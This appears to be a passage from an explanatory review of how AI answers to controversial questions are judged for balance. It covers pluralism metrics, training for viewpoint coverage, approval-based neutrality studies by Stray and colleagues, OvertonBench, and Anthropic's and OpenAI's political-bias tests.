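Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example with two equally large groups. People in one group choose an option 80 per cent of the time, and those in the other choose it 20 per cent of the time. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall average of 50 per cent but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

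A model's answers can also closely match the distribution of people's views while leaving out a minority view entirely. Suppose people divide 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three views, and a model divides its answers 70, 30 and 0. Only a tenth of its answers would have to change to match people's views, but the view held by one person in ten never appears.

Distributional pluralism is still useful for its intended purposes, such as simulating a population or trying out a survey. Varied answers can also benefit the public. Diaz and colleagues warn that unequal exposure can make people's experiences of a subject more alike, and the same could happen if every user read an identical summary of the zoo debate. A designer could require both sides in every answer but randomise which comes first and which of the less common arguments appear, so that readers would learn different details without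 missing a whole side.

Overton pluralism protects the individual reader better, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The evidence test could have admitted the bacterial theory of ulcers when few doctors believed it. The popularity test could admit a widespread falsehood unless another rule excluded it. To limit false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

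### From one-sided samples to trained coverage

Earlier models moved from distributional towards Overton pluralism without being trained specifically to do so. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2, trained only to continue text, with the chat version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful. They asked both models for five answers to each of 434 controversial questions and had GPT-4 label the answers "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

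Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat version gave many more answers labelled "both" and was more consistent from one sample to the next. Its answers were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. It could put both sides into one answer partly because it had no fixed word limit.

A label of "both" doesn't show how much space each side got, or whether both sides deserved any. For example, one question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Llama 2 is also several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

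Developers have since begun to train for pluralism directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, had a model first list perspectives and then write a summary of them. For each prompt the model wrote several responses, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score had three parts:

- coverage, the share of reference perspectives that matched a perspective on the model's list
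- uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that didn't repeat another
- format, a small reward for following the required layout

Each listed perspective could match only one reference perspective, so one vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several. The reward weighted coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer as training pushed the model toward higher coverage.

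On the researchers' own test, a trained model with eight billion parameters scored 47.2 out of 100 for coverage. The same model without this training scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. Training also improved the small model well beyond its own data, raising its score from 0.337 to 0.428 on an adapted version of the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on that test, at 0.441.

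The score does not measure whether the views in an answer are real. If the zoo answer listed three real views and one invented one, its coverage would be 3/4 and its uniqueness 4/4. Removing the invented view would leave coverage at 3/4 and make uniqueness 3/3, so neither would improve. A penalty for perspectives that don't match the reference set would fix this, but it would also lower the scores of answers with real views that the set lacks. That risk is serious here because a language model wrote the original perspectives, although people later reviewed them.

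*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a method that aims for distributional pluralism instead. A developer sets target shares for positions on a scale between two poles. During training, one model picks out the prompts that concern this scale and another rates several responses to each. In a preliminary test, developers could control these shares while still training the model towards a separate goal. However, the shares apply across responses, so a 50-50 target could produce one-sided answers, half favouring each pole. A target at the midpoint would avoid that, but a vague answer that made neither case would also meet it.

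### Listing viewpoints before writing

A designer can use the same two steps without training a new model. For questions that invite debate, *Typed-RAG* (2025) has a language model name two to five perspectives and write a deliberately slanted search query for each. The system then retrieves passages and writes a response for each perspective, and a final mediation step combines the responses into one short answer.

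The list restores a fixed set of items for that one answer. An auditor can compare the list with a reference set before writing begins, and later check that every listed view appears in the text. A word limit for each view would restore a fixed budget. The designer would still have to choose the limits, since listing four views doesn't mean each should get a quarter of the answer.

Separate responses also keep a side's case from depending on where it appears, but only until the mediator rewrites them. The mediator could still reduce the opponents' response to one hedged clause. To prevent this, the system could print the separate responses unchanged, or compare the final text with them and restore any argument that had lost its substance. Printing them unchanged would keep the arguments independent, but a reader who wants to see them tested needs a mediator.

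No procedure can guarantee a complete list. A list limited to five views leaves out the sixth, and a view the model has never encountered won't appear in its answer. Wu and Bodhwani note that changing the weights of the views already on a list can't recover one that is missing. A designer can search more widely, consult people with different opinions and let readers report omissions, but these steps only make omissions less likely.

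Random variation can't make up for such a gap either, because a view missing from the list can't be drawn. Even with a complete list, drawing one view at a time would show most readers only one side.

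## Judging balance by readers on each side

Counting how much of an answer each side gets requires a unit, such as words or first mentions, and every unit leaves something out. The main alternative is to ask people who hold each view whether the answer treats them fairly. An opponent of zoos, for example, takes in an answer's length, order, framing and verdict together.

### Maximum equal approval

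The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). The paper proposes that the same percentage of people on each side should approve of an assistant's answer to a controversial question, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly represents their view among others, even if they would prefer a different answer. Stray calls this standard maximum equal approval.

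The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, whose test is whether all the major participants in a dispute could agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. But Stray's rule weights small and large groups equally, unlike Wikipedia's due weight rule. If only one person in ten opposed zoos, the opponents' approval rate would still count as much as the supporters'.

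Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put the definition in mathematical form. They first find the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Among the answers on the frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The scores in this zoo example are invented:

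| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for zoos | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Only the case against zoos | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Half the words for each side | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 45% of the words for supporters, 55% for opponents | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides prefer every other answer, so it isn't on the frontier. The rule selects the answer that gives opponents slightly more words. Sides given the same number of words may not approve of an answer equally, so equalizing approval can require unequal space.

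The rule can give odd results when there are few answers to choose from. If one answer scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.62 with opponents, and another scores 0.61 and 0.63, the rule picks the second. That lowers the supporters' score by 0.19 to raise the opponents' score by 0.01. Maximising the lower of the two scores would select the first answer instead. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and found the choice made little difference.

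They give two main reasons for making approval equal on both sides. The first is that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, so that people who disagree still use the same source. The second is that people might choose equal treatment if they didn't know which side they would be on, a test from the philosopher John Rawls. They accept that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. So measuring approval doesn't settle what a viewpoint is due, because someone still has to decide how much approval each side should have.

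Stray argues that a neutral answer can change readers' opinions. A system trained to have no effect on opinion would have to withhold any argument good enough to change someone's mind. By this reasoning, the shifts in opinion after people read AI answers do not prove bias by themselves, since they could be caused by good arguments rather than omissions.

### Equal space and nearly equal approval

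Stray and colleagues tested their definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they prepared ten questions that ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Nearly all were adapted from Reddit posts. Five models each answered every question in about 150 words.

One of the models, GPT-5.4, also wrote a one-sided answer for each side. It then condensed the two into a balanced answer with a neutral opening, one paragraph for each side, and a neutral closing. If the two paragraphs filled different numbers of lines, the researchers had the model try again. For each issue, each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

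Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The table gives the average approval among participants on the more conservative and the more liberal side of the issues.

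| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, equal space came with nearly equal approval. Compared with GPT-5.4's default answers, the balanced ones gained 0.08 in approval on the conservative side and lost 0.03 on the liberal side. They were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and were the best answer by the approval rule for 12.

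Grok's default answers had an equally small gap, but both sides liked them less, and they reached the frontier on only one issue. Averaging across issues also hides leans in opposite directions. The liberal side approved of the answers more on abortion and affirmative action, and the conservative side approved of them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

Both sides rated the balanced answers 0.06 lower than answers that argued only their own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

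The experiment doesn't show how much of the approval came from equal space. The balanced answers also had a neutral closing and drew on a full case for each side, and no group read a version that split the space 60 to 40. About 19 people read each of the 1,600 answers, which is too few to assess any single answer, so the scores are averages over many texts. Alternating the order cancels out any advantage a side gets from coming first.

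### Counting the groups that feel represented

Two sides are often too few, even for questions that sound like a choice between two policies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, which measures Overton pluralism by asking people with different viewpoints whether an answer represents them. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values in areas such as family, work and religion.

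Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. They wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, so the viewpoints came from the participants instead of a prepared list. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

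One question was whether the government should regulate carbon emissions strictly or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three groups:

| Group | People | OpenAI's o4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 49 | covered | not covered |
| Rules balanced against economic impact | 3 | not covered | covered |
| No regulation | 8 | not covered | not covered |
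| Score, groups counted equally | | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Score, groups weighted by size | | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The two models get the same unweighted score, although one satisfied 49 people and the other, Llama, satisfied three. If one of those three had given a slightly lower rating, Llama's score might have fallen to zero.

Over all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and about 0.41 out of 1. Choosing the best of the eight models' answers for each group would have raised the score only to 0.69. Rankings depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came first on the questions about values and last on the political ones, where o4-mini did best. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would score.

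People may recognise their view in an answer and still give it a 3 because the answer also presents other views or states theirs weakly, so a low score doesn't always mean that the answer leaves views out. This makes the test stricter than checking for arguments on a list. But it doesn't penalise favouring one side, whereas under the approval rule an added viewpoint can lower approval among people who reject it.

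Since surveys are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the participants. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a person's written view and that person's ratings of other answers, and had it predict the missing rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction.

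The researchers report a correlation of 0.88 between the models' rankings by human ratings and by predicted ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, which makes agreement much easier. When all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores in the paper, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in the predicted ones. The automated judge may be useful for a first check on one new model, but these results are weak evidence that it could rank a whole set.

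Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with those from an earlier study in which people judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. In that study, zero means neutral and a negative score means a Democratic lean, and all seven models in the comparison had negative scores. The correlation was −0.41, so the more pluralistic models tended to be further towards the Democrats, not closer to neutral.

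Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and that an answer with more views can look biased. With only seven models and 15 questions, the correlation could easily be due to chance. The balanced answers in the approval study are also evidence that this trade-off isn't necessary, since they included both sides and still won almost equal approval.

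### How developers test their own models

AI companies mostly use language models as judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposite political positions on the same topic, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether both responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

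Two equally good one-sided essays would pass this test of even-handedness. The test therefore measures whether supporters and opponents of zoos get equal help with their own case, but not whether someone who asks "Should zoos exist?" gets a balanced answer. The separate score for opposing views comes closer to measuring balance within an answer, and it was much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of responses, the highest figure Anthropic reports.

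Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85 per cent of the time. Graders that agree can still make the same mistake, and people may disagree because they have different views of what is fair. The two models also sometimes applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

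OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
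- refusing without a good reason

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Uneven coverage was among the three most common faults. Strongly worded liberal questions distorted answers more than strongly worded conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers is presumably much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of those could show bias. The test excludes web search, so it can't detect an imbalance caused by the choice of sources.

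A good result on a company's own test doesn't guarantee equal approval from readers on each side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the five defaults, though it is a later model than those OpenAI tested. Brookings also says it is unclear whether developers can game their own tests. This concern applies more to OpenAI, whose test Brookings considers impossible to reproduce, than to Anthropic, which has published its questions and grading instructions.

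The companies' published rules are broader than their tests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". They want it to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude may change these defaults. The passage doesn't specify how much space each view should get. It makes readers' approval part of the standard, but the word "rightly" implies that approval alone isn't enough.

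OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The rules listed in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* include "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule that lets users ask for any perspective on the spectrum of opinion. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that nobody can separate "important context" from controversy. A survey of readers on each side would at least show when one side considers the chosen context unfair.

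### Flattery and falsehood

People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In the study by Stray and colleagues, 36 per cent of participants who liked a one-sided answer said, in effect, that it agreed with their own view, compared with 10 per cent of those who liked a balanced answer. Fairness ratings have the same weakness. On average, people rated a balanced answer at most 2 per cent less fair than one that argued only their own case. Asking readers on one side whether an answer is fair will therefore rarely reveal that it leaves out the other side.

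Stray's rule protects against this by requiring approval from both sides, since an answer that flatters supporters of zoos will annoy opponents. But this works only if both sides judge the same text. An assistant that guessed each user's politics and argued for that side could get approval of about 0.74 from conservatives and 0.75 from liberals. Those scores would be higher than the 0.68 and 0.69 for balanced answers, even though each user would read only one side.

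Readers on both sides may also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which should push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. This check fails when neither side knows that a claim is wrong. If an answer greatly overstated how long elephants live in zoos, an opponent of zoos who had never seen the figures might still approve of it. Readers also can't notice that an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard.

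An answer has to be factually accurate before anyone rates its balance, because requiring equal approval from readers on each side of a settled fact would risk false balance. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluded questions such as whether the climate is changing. Stray is more willing to include fringe views, and would give a user who believes in a flat Earth the best arguments for it, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth prove stronger.

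### Who speaks for each side

Approval also depends on whom the researchers ask. Stray and colleagues recruited through the survey platform Prolific and aimed for 45 per cent conservatives, 40 per cent liberals and 15 per cent moderates. Conservatives were harder to find, so the researchers raised their pay from $2.25 to $3.00. The study averages approval within each side, so having more liberals than conservatives wouldn't directly tilt the result, but the participants may not be typical of their side. For example, a mild opponent of zoos might accept an answer that an animal rights campaigner would find insulting.

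The question used to divide readers into sides also matters. On abortion, the study grouped people who want it legal in all cases with people who want it legal in most. Party labels would not have been a good substitute, since most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others.

Stray and colleagues suggest a mathematical method for choosing the sides. An algorithm that selects k positions to represent a population can guarantee representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the people, or a quarter of them if there are four positions. Stray thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups, and even with five, the guarantee doesn't cover views held by less than 20 per cent of people. The method deliberately ignores the quality of a group's arguments, because its purpose is to represent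 people, not ideas.

### Partisans and the hostile media effect

People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If this effect were strong enough, approval would measure readers' resentment instead of the balance of the text. Stray suggests that even the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20 per cent of each side.

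The effect looks modest in the 2026 study. Only 4 per cent of the ratings of balanced answers were very negative. A language model sorted the written comments behind these ratings and found complaints of one-sidedness in 45 per cent of them, although the answers gave both sides the same number of lines. That amounts to fewer than 2 per cent of all readers of balanced answers. Others objected to balance itself, including a participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But paid survey participants may be less partisan than people who seek out political arguments.

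If both sides distrust AI equally, approval falls on both sides and the answers can still be compared. The comparison is harder to interpret when one side is more distrustful. In the invented zoo scores, opponents may have given the evenly divided answer only 0.60 because it presented their case badly, or because they distrust AI in general. The rule gives their case more space either way. A group that knew its ratings shaped the answers could even gain space by deliberately rating them low. Asking the same people to rate answers on uncontested subjects would help separate general distrust from objections to the text, but it wouldn't stop deliberate low ratings.

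### Using shares and approval together

Shares and approval have different weaknesses, so each can help explain a surprising result from the other. Suppose an answer about zoos gives each side half the words, but opponents of zoos approve of it much less than supporters do. An auditor can check whether the answer raises the opponents' arguments only to rebut them, or whether it mentions only a general concern about animals where a campaigner would describe a particular enclosure. If neither is true and opponents give low ratings to answers on every subject, general distrust is the likelier cause.

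Readers on both sides may approve of an answer that gives one side only a third of the words. That side's case may take less space to explain, but the answer may also be too vague to offend anyone, or may omit an argument that few readers know. Comparing the answer with a reference set of arguments would reveal an omission that approval scores can't.

Cost is another reason to combine them. The 7,434 participants in the 2026 study received $2.25 to $3.00 each, roughly $17,000 to $22,000 in total, and the study covered only 20 issues in one country. A company could count words, first mentions and rebuttals in a very large number of answers, and use surveys only for a sample and for answers with unusual counts.

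Researchers could also test which counts matter to readers. Stray and colleagues have published all 1,600 answers with the ratings from each side. Anyone can measure how many words each answer gives each side, which side comes first and which arguments are dismissed, then test how well these features predict approval. Because few people rated each answer, the analysis would have to pool many answers. It could still provide weights based on people's reactions to written answers, which the discount curves for search results don't capture.
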